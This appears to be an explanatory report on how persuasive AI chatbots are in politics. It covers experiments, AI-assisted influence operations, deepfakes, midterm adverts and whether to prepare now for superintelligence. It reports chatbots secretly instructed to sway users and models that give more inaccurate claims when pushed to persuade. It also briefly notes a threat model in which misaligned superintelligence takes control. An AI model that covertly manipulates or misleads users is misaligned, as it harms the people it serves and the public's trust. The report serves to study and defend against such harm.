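In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, which had raised more than £800,000 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. Compared with a control group, people gave 6.6 pence more after talking to a canvasser and 21.3 pence more after talking to AI. AI's effect was over three times as large, but that ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' effect could plausibly be between 1.5 and 11.6 pence. The difference of 14.7 pence is more reliable. People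 may give more readily from a bonus they have just received than from their own savings.

Typing may also have put the canvassers at a disadvantage, since canvassing normally happens face to face. Hackenburg and colleagues point to earlier research in which political messages were only slightly more persuasive on video than in text, so the medium may not explain much of the gap. But all the persuaders in the study were strangers to the people they talked to, so AI might not be more persuasive than a friend or a family doctor.

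### Where the lead comes from

In the first experiment, the debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took around 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. In the second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues therefore added a version of the AI that had to wait about as long as a debater and write messages of about the same length. With these limits, the AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The estimated difference was 0.0 points, with a margin of error of less than two points.

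The restricted AI made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation, compared with about 37 for the unrestricted one. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. Participants also rated the restricted AI's arguments as weaker and felt they had learned less from it, though they found it more human.

This is good but not conclusive evidence that AI is more persuasive than people because it supplies more information. The restriction changed speed and length together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. It also can't show whether each extra claim persuades a little, whether a longer list is more likely to include the one argument that works on a particular person, or whether people take a long list as a sign of a strong case. The chat software slowed the human persuaders too, by blocking pasting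 to keep out AI-written text and by not letting them type while they waited for a reply. A campaigner able to paste from a file of prepared answers could close some of the gap with AI.

McKenna worried more about the quantity of AI persuasion than its quality. Within a single conversation, the two are much the same, because more persuasive conversations tend to contain more claims. This may limit how much further AI can improve. Going from 12 claims to 37 came with about 4 more points of persuasion. If tripling the claims again came with the same gain, another 4 points would take more than 100 claims in a 14-minute conversation, or about eight a minute, which few people could absorb. Further gains would then have to come from choosing better claims or talking to people for longer.

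### What makes one model more persuasive than another

To predict how fast this threat will grow, defenders need to know which kinds of progress make models more persuasive. The main source is *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), an earlier and larger study. Between December 2024 and May 2025, 76,977 British adults each talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political positions. The researchers varied the models' size, training, instructions and information about the user.

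| Change | Gain (points) | Persuasive effect without it (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ten times as much computing power in training (predicted) | 1.6 | 10.6 |
| Persuasion training, open-weight models | 2.3 | 7.3 |
| Persuasion training, commercial models | 0.6 | 9.8 |
| Instructions to supply facts and evidence | 2.3 | 8.3 |
| Information about the user | 0.4 | 8.5 |

The persuasion training that worked used a second model, trained on past conversations to predict which replies would change someone's mind. This model chose the most promising of a dozen or more drafts. It raised the persuasive effect of a small version of Meta's Llama from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. Anyone can download Llama, so a commercial developer's safeguards would not stop a group with little money from doing the same.

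Ordinary updates can increase persuasiveness even more. GPT-4o's March 2025 version beat its August 2024 version by 3.5 points. Hackenburg and colleagues believe the two were the same size and differed only in the training OpenAI added after pretraining. They estimate that even a hundredfold increase in computing power would add only 3.2 points. Persuasiveness could therefore jump with a routine release, and a model's size is a poor guide to how persuasive it is. Developers have since replaced most of the models in these experiments, so the measurements probably understate what the best current models can do, though only testing can show by how much.

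Personalisation added little, despite years of concern about "microtargeting", the tailoring of political messages to individuals. The researchers gave models a person's starting opinion and reasons and, in some conditions, details such as age and party, but the gain never exceeded one point. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than generic ones. It found no clear benefit from interaction either, but in the much larger *Levers* experiments a conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message. The larger study is better evidence on interaction, because a small sample can easily miss a difference of three points.

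### Adverts, elections and a disagreement about facts

Many voters see campaign adverts. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared chatbots with adverts in the first of two experiments, which together involved 19,145 people. A chatbot that argued for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower, in-state rate of college tuition raised the share of people who supported this by 20.3 percentage points, while a video of a human advocate raised it by 13.5. Counting supporters in this way gives higher figures than measuring support on a 0–100 scale.

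On a second issue, the minimum wage, chatbots had an effect of 13.6 points, compared with 5.9 for an advert. This comparison is weaker because the video failed to play, so Chen and colleagues adjusted a figure from an earlier experiment. In that experiment, which used an older model, they found no significant difference between AI and human persuasion.

The videos lasted 30 to 60 seconds, though, while the typical chatbot wrote 614 words, which take two or three minutes to read. The videos may have been more persuasive per minute. A campaign can also show an advert to people who wouldn't agree to discuss college tuition with a chatbot.

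In the second experiment, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest overall effect, at 18.7 points, followed by OpenAI's GPT-5 at 15.6, Google's Gemini 3 at 14.7 and xAI's Grok 4 at 11.8. The overall estimates are imprecise, but the models ranked in the same order on both issues, and Claude also came first and Grok last overall in the first experiment.

In the *Levers* experiments, telling a model to supply facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than just telling it to persuade. Chen and colleagues gave their models the same instruction but found no overall benefit. It helped Claude and Grok but cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 points to 11.0. Without the instruction, GPT-5 had been unusually likely to urge people to do something, such as call their state representative. Conversations with more of this urging tended to produce larger shifts, but those with more sources and numbers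 did not.

This last pattern is only a correlation, since a chatbot might start urging action once someone already seems convinced. The drop in GPT-5's effect is stronger causal evidence because the researchers assigned the instructions at random. The most likely explanation is that the best approach differs between models. Information can explain why AI is more persuasive than slow human typists even if providing it isn't the best strategy for every AI. A defender who trains a monitor to spot fact-heavy messages could therefore miss some of the most persuasive ones.

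Opinions about well-known candidates may be harder to move than opinions about policies. The Star's *Studies* (2025) reports on experiments by Lin and colleagues around real elections. Before the 2024 American election, chatbots moved Donald Trump's supporters almost 4 points towards Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland in 2025, they moved opposition supporters by up to 10 points. The American effect may have been smaller because most Americans had known about Trump for years and had little left to learn. Nature Asia (2025) notes that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so a hidden campaign might be more or less persuasive.

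### The trade-off with accuracy

In the *Levers* experiments, changes that made models more persuasive usually made them less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues used an AI with web search to check 466,769 claims, and its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% of the claims accurate. But when the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was instructed to supply facts, its accuracy was 62%, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers estimated that a model with every persuasive advantage combined would have an effect of 15.9 points, and that 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16% of claims in the average condition.

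The false claims don't seem to be what persuades people. When the researchers told one Llama model to make things up, it made more false claims but did not become more persuasive. In Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, David Rand, who worked on both the *Levers* study and the election experiments, says, "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth." The false claims may appear because a model that has to produce many facts runs out of good ones.

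Errors can also favour one side. In a commentary that Nature Asia quotes, Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai warn that AI persuasion can spread "uneven inaccuracies even under explicit instructions to remain truthful", because models contain more information about some subjects than others.

In the comparison with expert persuaders, the share of a partner's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether participants thought the partner had lied. Participants also felt just as well informed by false claims as by true ones. Requiring persuasive chatbots to be accurate would spare the public many false beliefs, but it probably wouldn't make the chatbots much less persuasive.

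People resist persuasion when they distrust the source. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had ChatGPT argue against common misconceptions about economics and found it less persuasive when participants believed it was politically biased. Such distrust would protect people from a propagandist, but here it kept some participants from correcting a mistake, because ChatGPT was defending the consensus among economists.

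### From opinions to actions

A chatbot that is good at changing people's opinions isn't necessarily good at getting them to act, which is often what propagandists want. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and child poverty. Signing required a name and an email address. After talking with a chatbot for about seven minutes, people were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign than the control group in one experiment and 19.7 points more likely in the other.

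The versions of the chatbot that changed opinions most did not win the most signatures. Instructing the chatbot to supply information about the issue had the largest effect on opinions but the smallest on signatures, adding 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 when the chatbot could combine several techniques. Hackenburg and colleagues found no correlation between effects on opinions and effects on actions, but they compared only 15 versions in one experiment and eight in the other, too few to rule out a moderate correlation.

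Opinions shifted mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported it. A campaign that talked only to its own side could therefore fill a petition or a public meeting without changing opinion polls, and a defender who watched only the polls would miss it.

### How long the effects last

Persuasion that fades overnight matters only if it happens on the day of a decision. In the *Levers* study, 36% to 42% of the persuasive effect of talking to GPT-4o remained a month later.

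The longest follow-up comes from the comparison with expert persuaders. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again, and 2,782 people from the first three experiments rated the same policies, typically ten months after the original conversations. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. Participants in the donation experiment received a new £1 after about four and a half months, and neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

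At least some of the change in opinion was probably real, since 1.9 points of it remained ten months later. Participants in an experiment sometimes give the answer they think the researchers want, but it is hard to see why they would still do so after that long.

One small study, *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), found no fading. It measured how far about 50 people shifted their moral judgments in the direction a chatbot had argued for, and the shift was larger after two weeks than straight after the conversation. With so few people, the increase could easily be due to chance, so the much larger studies are a better guide.

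Because the effect fades, a million conversations in the final week before the dam referendum would affect the result far more than a million the year before. Defences would need to be at full strength in the last days before a vote. A campaign might sustain the effect by talking to the same people repeatedly, but these experiments didn't test multiple persuasive conversations on the same subject.

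### When people choose what to talk about

Almost all of these experiments paid people to have a political conversation. Outside an experiment, most people would rather ask a chatbot about everyday matters. Velez and colleagues built their own chatbot service to test persuasion during this kind of use. They recruited 3,160 American voters, who first spent four weeks getting used to the service. For the next eight weeks, the researchers paid them to have at least ten conversations a week on any subject they liked. The researchers secretly instructed the chatbot to argue against some participants' opinions of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation.

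The secret campaign shifted opinion about a tenth as much as one open conversation on the subject. The share of people who supported the position changed by about 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from zero, compared with 21 points for the open conversation.

Part of the reason is that the chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, even though Velez and colleagues had chosen a topic with many natural openings and, partway through, added economic news and suggested questions to create more. Four in ten people in the group never saw it mentioned. Even among those who did, the estimated effect was only about a fifth as large as the open conversation's. A passing remark about basic income in a chat about household bills contains far less information than a full argument.

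Secrecy also made people in the group slightly more likely to call the chatbot biased and slightly less willing to keep using it. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) found a similar drawback to secrecy in an online shopping experiment. When the chatbot openly promoted certain books, with a "Sponsored" label and a warning beforehand, 55.5% of people chose one of them, compared with 40.7% when it had to hide the promotion.

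These results should reduce fears that the owner of a popular chatbot could change public opinion across a country with one hidden instruction. They are less reassuring about people who raise the subject themselves. In a side experiment, Velez and colleagues asked participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which described it more favorably to some of them than to others. The effect was nearly half as large as that of the open conversation about basic income, and well over half of the social media effect remained three weeks later. A voter who asks a slanted chatbot about the dam is in much the same position. An owner could also train a model to persuade, which Velez and colleagues did not try.

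Each participant in the experiments also heard from only one persuader, while voters in a referendum would hear from both sides. If the government and the opposition had equally good chatbots and reached the same people, their efforts might largely cancel out. The 13 points that AI achieved in the laboratory are closer to what one side could gain if the other did not respond. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that, even if everyone could use the best models, the companies that make them would decide which positions the models argue for. If the leading chatbots would argue for the dam but refused to argue against it, they would help the campaign for the dam much more than the campaign against it, even though both had the same access.

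## Judging how much harm has reached the real world

Propagandists in many countries now use AI, but nobody has shown that AI-made propaganda changed the result of a national election. The evidence indicates that very large effects from fake websites, accounts and videos are unlikely, but it is much weaker on small effects, countries that few researchers study, and chatbots that people consult by choice.

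### What operators have done with AI

Much of the public record comes from AI developers, who can see what people ask their models to do and ban those who break the rules. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) came two years after the company began publishing cases of misuse. It found that operators typically combine AI with older tools such as websites and social media accounts, and that one Chinese operator used more than one AI model.

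An Iranian operation from the 2024 American election is typical of the early cases. OpenAI's *Operation “STORM-2035”* (2024) describes how the operators published long articles on five websites and posted short comments in English and Spanish under more than a dozen invented identities on X and one on Instagram. OpenAI had reported in August 2024 that most of the posts it found drew few or no likes, shares or comments.

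Anthropic's *Operating Multi-Client Influence Networks Across Platforms* describes a more ambitious commercial service, which the company exposed in 2025. The operator used Anthropic's model, Claude, to run more than 100 fake accounts on X and Facebook for several clients. Claude wrote comments and also decided when each account should like, share or answer a real person's post. The accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real users, but none of their posts went viral, and the operator seems to have preferred a steady presence to sudden attention.

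OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) covers Chinese accounts that tried to reach a YouTuber's audience instead of building their own. They drafted messages in the names of invented Americans and Chinese immigrants, encouraging the YouTuber to make videos about the failures of US policy. OpenAI thought the tactic was new. The same operation tried to stir up anger about data centres and tariffs, but PC Gamer's *OpenAI says it busted a shadowy Chinese operation* sums up the result as "basically nothing". Paganini's *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation* (2026) describes another operation, probably Russian, that used the "International Burke Institute" as a respectable front. This supposed community of experts in Israel published an index of countries' "sovereignty" and promoted pro-Russian views.

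The Iranian effort that OpenAI reported in October 2026 got further. According to *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026), the operators used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and write their copy, and tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized news outlets around the world. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, said the work read so authentically that it was "being published by legitimate outlets". The operators did not need to plagiarise, as the Russian front in Syria had done, and it was plagiarism that exposed that front.

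In *The Breakout Scale* (2020), Ben Nimmo, an investigator who later joined OpenAI, proposed a six-step scale for comparing such cases. An operation on the lowest step stays within one community on one platform. It reaches the fourth step when mainstream media repeat its material, the fifth when celebrities or politicians do, and the sixth when it provokes a policy response or a call for violence. OpenAI put Storm-2035 on the second step. The seven Iranian journalists may have reached the fourth, if small outlets count as mainstream media. But the scale measures how far material travels, so an operation may reach the fourth step without changing anyone's mind.

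Developers can report only the operations they catch on their own models. Schroeder and colleagues cite experiments in which small open-weight models on ordinary computers cut the time and cost of writing short political posts in the voice of an invented person. Nobody has yet tested the method in a real coordinated campaign, but no developer would see posts written this way. A developer that bans an operation early can't know how far it would have spread. Developers also have some interest in reporting that the operations they caught achieved little. Their reports are therefore good evidence of what operators try, but poor evidence of how many others are trying it or how well it works.

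### The elections of 2024

Many people expected deepfakes to disrupt the elections of 2024. Campaigns did use them, often without trying to fool anyone. NPR (2024) describes a video in which Golkar, an Indonesian party, used a deepfake of the dictator Suharto, who had died in 2008, to endorse its candidates. Suharto's son-in-law, whom Golkar supported, won the presidency soon afterward. The video may have reminded some voters of a past they missed, but Golkar could have done the same with old footage and an actor's voice. In India, people forwarded AI-made memes to their friends.

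VICE reports that the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI and data science, found almost no evidence that AI had affected that year's European elections. The institute counted 16 AI-made items that went viral during the British general election and 11 during the French and European Parliament elections combined.

Well-known people in the United States spread false claims without needing AI. PolitiFact cites Donald Trump's repeated claim that illegal immigrants were being brought in to vote. Voting by non-citizens is extremely rare, but by October 2024 more than half of Americans said the issue concerned them. PolitiFact also cites a study that found AI-generated images spread less widely than traditional memes, although some AI memes did spread.

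Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reached a similar conclusion in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024). They found no intent to deceive in half of the cases, and judged that someone could have made similar content without AI at modest cost in the rest. This is a strong point about the forgeries of 2024, but it holds only while propagandists can make what they want cheaply without AI. For example, a misleading caption can replace a fake photograph, but not an AI system that holds 100 conversations.

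Slovakia's September 2023 election is the best candidate for one decided by a forgery. Two days before the vote, a fake recording appeared in which Michal Šimečka, the leader of a liberal party, seemed to discuss rigging it. His party finished second, about five points behind. Lluis de Nadal and Peter Jančárik argue in *Beyond the Deepfake Hype* (2024) that the popular account, in which the recording swung the election, is too simple, because much of the electorate was already receptive to pro-Russian disinformation. Nobody can know how the vote would have gone without the recording. But it would have had to change many minds in two days, and the experiments on AI persuasion give no reason to expect that from a single clip.

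### AI adverts in the 2026 midterms

American campaigns used AI far more in 2026. The Wesleyan Media Project published the May figure in *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026) and the September figure in *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026). Xinhua reported the project's October count. The last total is from Deck's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (2026), which credits the journalism organisation Poynter.

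| Date of report in 2026 | AI adverts found | Spending on them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 28 May | 33 | at least $19.7 million |
| 4 September | 164 | just under $80 million |
| Mid-October | 220 | more than $137 million |
| 12 November, after the election | not given | $187 million |

The Wesleyan researchers found the adverts by following news reports, searching for AI disclaimers and watching for AI visuals in the adverts they already tracked. They therefore missed adverts whose use of AI was well hidden, and they call their totals an undercount. Part of the growth during the year came from campaigns buying more airtime, as they always do when an election approaches.

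The totals are also small compared with overall campaign advertising. According to Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (2026), all advertising for the election cycle had passed $7 billion by 29 October. Even the $187 million that Deck reports is less than 3% of that.

*Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that more than 70% of AI campaign videos did not disclose their use of AI. *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads* (Ridout and Franz, 2026) attributes the lack of disclosure to a patchwork of state laws.

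Some of the adverts were hard to call true or false. In March, the Republican committee that works to elect senators released a video that showed James Talarico, the Democratic candidate in Texas, reading his own posts from X. Talarico had written the posts, as PolitiFact explains, but AI had made the footage, so a fact-checker who looked only at the words would have found nothing wrong.

Opinions about the adverts' effect changed after the election. Earlier in the year, political strategists and experts told Reuters (2026) that the adverts appeared to be working. Reuters also cited a 2025 study in which people struggled to identify deepfake videos and the videos affected their opinions. After the vote, Javaid (2026) published *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*. Republican-affiliated groups had produced 90% of the AI adverts, according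 to Deck, and the party suffered what Javaid calls "bruising" losses. Talarico won even though deepfakes had targeted him more than most candidates.

These results show that AI adverts don't guarantee victory, but they can't show that the adverts had no effect, because nobody knows how Republicans would have done without them. Campaigns may also have aimed the adverts at the opponents who worried them most, and those opponents would tend to do well even if every advert lost them votes.

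In *Postmortem of AI ads* (Javaid, 2026), strategists said campaigns were still learning to use AI. Javaid adds that the data AI companies gathered during the campaign will help them aim future adverts at very specific audiences. More precise targeting may bring smaller gains than the industry hopes, because personal information added little to persuasion in experiments. But it could save a campaign the cost of showing adverts to people who will never vote for it.

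### Why small effects are hard to find

Suppose researchers could randomly choose which voters see a set of AI adverts, and the adverts move the vote by one percentage point. In a close race, they would need about 39,000 voters in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The number comes from the standard formula for comparing two proportions,

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²,

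where *p* is the share of people who support the candidate (0.5 here) and *d* is the effect (0.01). Halving the effect quadruples the number of voters required, so half a point would take about 157,000 in each group. Outside an experiment the task is harder still, because the people who see an advert differ from those who don't, and the economy or a scandal can move an election by several points in the same weeks.

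A lack of evidence is therefore stronger evidence against a large effect than a small one. Pollsters and campaigns would probably have noticed if AI adverts had moved ten voters in every hundred, but probably nobody would have noticed a shift of one in two hundred. Bode and Groome's *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (2026), written after researchers met in Washington just before the midterms, still lists AI's effectiveness among the fundamental open questions.

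The closest thing to a field study of a covert operation is Wack and colleagues' work on DC Weekly, a fake news site that published more after it switched to AI, with articles that stayed as persuasive as before. Wack and colleagues measured persuasiveness by showing people the articles in a survey, which couldn't measure how many Americans would have found the site themselves or what those readers went on to believe. The political effect of the increased output is therefore still unknown.

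In February 2026, the International AI Safety Report, written by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, concluded that the use of AI for manipulation was documented but not widespread, and that it might increase as models improved. This still seems right about covert manipulation, but open use of AI in American campaign adverts has since grown, reaching more than nine times the May total by November.

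Changed votes are only one kind of harm. In *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (Hendrix, 2026), Larry Norden of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, says that election officials increasingly face threats of violence because of false claims about elections. He attributes part of this to AI. If an official resigns after such threats, that is a real loss even if no votes changed. Nate Persily, a law professor at Stanford, says in Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026) that Americans are losing faith in the institutions that tell them what is true, and that AI "exacerbates that trend". One person NPR interviewed about the 2024 elections described a "general polluting of the information ecosystem" in which people began to give up.

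Trust in American institutions was falling long before chatbots existed, so it is hard to say how much of the decline AI caused. The lack of proof for electoral harms is not evidence that these other harms have occurred. They still deserve their own measurements, such as counts of threats and resignations, because a study of vote shares would miss them.

Most of the evidence also comes from rich countries where many people look for deception. Schroeder and colleagues cite a review of English-language research on AI and disinformation, which found a strong focus on American events and little attention to Africa. In Mali and Ethiopia, pressure and poor access to reliable sources can steer fact-checkers away from sensitive political claims, so an operation there might do more damage and leave less of a record. But an online campaign's direct reach in Africa is limited, because only 36% of people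 in the region used the internet in 2025, compared with 74% worldwide, and radio was the most common source of news in a survey of 38 African countries. Still, the people who are online include many of the journalists, officials and religious leaders whom people offline listen to.

### The sceptics' case

Some researchers predicted that AI would matter less than most people feared. In *Misinformation Reloaded?* (2023), Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argue that the amount of misinformation people consume depends more on demand than on supply. Falsehoods were plentiful and easy to produce before AI, but most people saw few of them because they got their news from familiar sources. The minority who consumed a lot of misinformation could already find as much as they wanted. Forgers also had photo-editing software, but often made crude fakes because those satisfied people who wanted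 to believe them.

Attention matters because readers' time is limited. Suppose a voter reads 50 news items a week, one of them false. If AI multiplies the number of false articles on the web by ten, she still has time for only 50 items and still gets most of them from the same newspaper. She will read more falsehoods only if the new ones get into the sources she already uses. This is why the seven Iranian journalists are more worrying than another thousand websites like DC Weekly.

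Mercier's *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) gives a psychological reason for doubt, arguing that people are not gullible. They compare a message with what they already believe, and ask whether its source is competent and shares their interests. Even notorious propaganda had limited success. Mercier cites research finding that Nazi radio increased antisemitism where it was already strong but not where it was weak.

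The philosopher Dan Williams argues in *The Marketplace of Rationalizations* (2023) that people often want reasons for beliefs that suit them, and that pundits and media outlets compete to supply those reasons in return for money and status. If he is right, when a defender removes one supplier of falsehoods, the audience will move to another. A propagandist using AI would also have to compete with the many existing suppliers.

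*Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) applied these arguments to elections, and later evidence mostly supports them. Operators keep making content that few people see, and politicians keep spreading falsehoods in speeches. In the largest burst of AI advertising so far, the side that paid for most of the adverts went on to lose heavily. Anyone who expects websites, fake accounts or adverts to have large effects on votes now bears the burden of proof.

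### Why chatbots may be different

The argument from scarce attention applies to messages people haven't asked for, such as a 30-second campaign advert shown to someone waiting for the football. Someone who asks a chatbot about the dam has already decided to pay attention, and may spend several minutes talking to it.

Mercier's theory is also less reassuring about conversation than about broadcasting. On his account, people reject weak messages from strangers but change their minds when they hear good reasons, especially if they can raise objections and get replies. That fairly describes the experiments in which AI won over nearly half of its opponents. A careful listener can judge whether an argument makes sense, but not whether dozens of factual claims are true. A well-informed chatbot could therefore persuade people even if they are as vigilant as Mercier thinks.

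The argument from demand can also count against the sceptics. If Williams is right that people look for rationalisations, AI may meet demand that previously went unmet. Before AI, someone who wanted a justification for an unusual belief had to find a pundit who shared it. A chatbot that agrees with its users can write a justification on request, even for a belief too rare to support a columnist.

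This matters only if people use chatbots for politics, and a fair number do. An American survey by the foundation of the political consultants' trade association, reported by Xinhua, found that about two in five voters had already received election details through an AI summary in a search engine. That was twice as many as planned to use AI to look into a race, so many of those who saw the summaries had probably not gone looking for AI. Lennart Luettgau and colleagues estimated in *Conversational AI Increases Political Knowledge as Effectively as Self-Directed Internet Search* (2025) that as many as 13% of eligible British voters had used a chatbot for political information relevant to their choice in the week before the 2024 election. Among people who used chatbots at all, the figure was 32%.

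The best evidence that asking chatbots about politics can be harmless comes from experiments that Luettgau and colleagues also ran, with 2,858 people. Participants who researched political issues with a chatbot came to believe more true statements and fewer false ones, and they improved as much as participants who searched the web. So widespread use of chatbots for political questions isn't in itself evidence of harm. But because so many people ask, if somebody did slant the answers, the slant would reach voters without the effort at which most influence operations have failed.

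No field study has measured what happens during an election when voters themselves ask a slanted chatbot how to vote. Sceptics can argue that people who look up a candidate are often committed voters, who are hard to persuade, and that few of them trust AI above all other sources. They can also cite the hidden campaign that Velez and colleagues tested, which hardly changed opinions.

### From a laboratory effect to a vote

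Laboratory effects look alarming because everyone in the experiment hears the message. A rough estimate for a whole electorate has to allow for people who never hear it and for those who forget it:

net shift = share of voters reached × effect on those reached × share of the effect that lasts until the vote.

All the figures in the following table are invented, but the effects and the share of them that lasts are similar in size to those found in experiments. In the first case, a campaign persuades 2% of voters to talk to its chatbot about the dam. In the others, 30% of voters use a popular chatbot whose owner has slanted it to favour the dam.

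| Invented case | Share reached | Effect (points) | Share that lasts | Net shift (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Campaign recruits voters to talk to its own chatbot | 2% | 10 | 40% | 0.08 |
| Every user of the popular chatbot asks it about the dam | 30% | 10 | 40% | 1.2 |
| One user in five asks it about the dam | 6% | 10 | 40% | 0.24 |
| It brings up the dam in conversations about other things | 30% | 1 | 40% | 0.12 |

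The second case produces 15 times the shift of the first, only because it reaches more people. But it unrealistically assumes that everyone who uses the chatbot discusses the dam with it. The last two cases relax that assumption in different ways, and most of the shift disappears. An analyst who multiplies a chatbot's total users by the effect measured in a laboratory will therefore overestimate the danger, perhaps by a factor of five or ten.

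A net shift is a change in average agreement, not in votes. Suppose, generously, that each one-point rise in agreement moves 1% of voters from No to Yes. Among ten million voters, the campaign's own chatbot would then move 8,000 people and change the margin by 16,000. The fully consulted chatbot would move 120,000 and change the margin by 240,000, or 2.4% of the vote. A change of 16,000 would decide only an extremely close referendum, while a change of 240,000 would decide many ordinary ones.

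The estimate is also very sensitive to its inputs. If each of the three figures in the second case could be half or double its stated value, the estimate could be anywhere from 0.15 to 9.6 points.

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks* (2025), a paper on chatbots and democracy by Zhongren Chen, Joshua Kalla and colleagues, starts from the same idea and also estimates cost. In the political scientist John Zaller's model, which the paper uses, a voter must first receive a message and then accept it. Receiving corresponds to the share reached in the calculation above, and accepting to the effect. The researchers measured acceptance in two survey experiments with 10,417 people, some of whom they questioned again later, and used real campaign figures to simulate what it would cost to get voters to take part.

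Researchers estimated that a campaign would pay $48 to $74 for each voter it persuaded by chatbot, compared with about $100 by traditional methods. They still concluded that chatbots did not pose a much greater threat than existing methods, because getting millions of people to talk to a political chatbot is harder than buying more adverts. Newer models have since been more persuasive than adverts in experiments, so the cost of persuading a voter by chatbot has probably fallen.

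If AI adverts in the 2026 midterms worked as well as traditional methods, at $100 a voter, $187 million would have persuaded about 1.9 million people. More than 100 million Americans usually vote in midterms, so this would be less than 2% of voters. A bad year for the party that bought most of the adverts could easily hide an effect that small. The adverts could still have mattered in a few close Senate races if they were concentrated there.

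The owner of a popular chatbot can reach people at almost no cost. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a campaign has to spend $4 on advertising for each person who agrees to a conversation, and one conversation in 20 wins a vote. Each vote then costs $80, nearly all of it spent on recruitment. The owner could have the same conversation for the few cents it takes to run the model. The framework's main reason for reassurance is that scaling up is difficult, but this difficulty protects voters much less from a company or government that controls a chatbot people already use than from a campaign that has to find an audience.

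## Deciding which threats need preparation now

Most of the seven threats need at least some preparation now, because some defences take years to build and some agreements will be out of reach once people know which side AI favours. Some people who expect AI to become far more capable than humans think preparing now is a waste of effort, because later AI will either solve the problem or make it irrelevant. They are right about some of the work a defender might do.

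### The case for waiting

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* states this argument in order to answer it. It concerns superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything. Written out in full, it has four premises:

1. Superintelligence will be either aligned, so that it does what people intend, or badly misaligned.
2. If it is badly misaligned, it will take control, and propaganda will no longer matter.
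3. If it is aligned, it will solve our other problems better and faster than we can.
4. Those problems will do no lasting harm before superintelligence exists.

If all four are true, people should work on alignment now and leave propaganda until later.

This is good advice for some problems. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of drug discovery. If AI will soon find new drugs much faster than chemists do, a chemist who tests compounds by hand today will help only the patients who fall ill before then.

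Propaganda is different, partly because aligned AI would not necessarily solve it. An aligned system does what someone intends, so if the government that wants the dam also controls the best AI, the system could be perfectly aligned with the government and write its propaganda. MacAskill and Moorhouse similarly argue that a group that used moderately capable AI to take over a country would also control the superintelligence that came later, so nobody else could use it to restore the balance of power. They expect this danger to come earlier than a takeover by AI itself, because it is easier for AI to help people who already have some power than to seize power alone.

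The premise about lasting harm is also doubtful. AI propaganda has arguably done little measurable damage to elections so far, and a few more years of it might be tolerable if superintelligence then put things right. Whether that holds depends on when superintelligence arrives. An American election official who waited for it would see no presidential election pass if it arrived in early 2028, but three (2028, 2032 and 2036) if it arrived in 2039. MacAskill and Moorhouse think an intelligence explosion may well begin within a decade, but accept that it may not happen this century.

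One argument for preparing early is that much preparation costs little if it turns out to be unnecessary, while waiting for certainty is like waiting to see smoke before buying home insurance. This argument supports cheap measures, such as a plan for what officials will do if a forged video appears. It is weaker for a new regulator or a national training programme, which would use money that a country could spend on other dangers.

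### When waiting fails

MacAskill and Moorhouse describe several conditions under which people should start early even if they expect superintelligence to be helpful.

Some problems may arrive before AI that can manage them, and epistemic disruption could be one such problem. Researchers can make helpful uses of AI available sooner by gathering good data or working out the right questions in advance. During very rapid progress, having these uses even a few months earlier could make a large difference.

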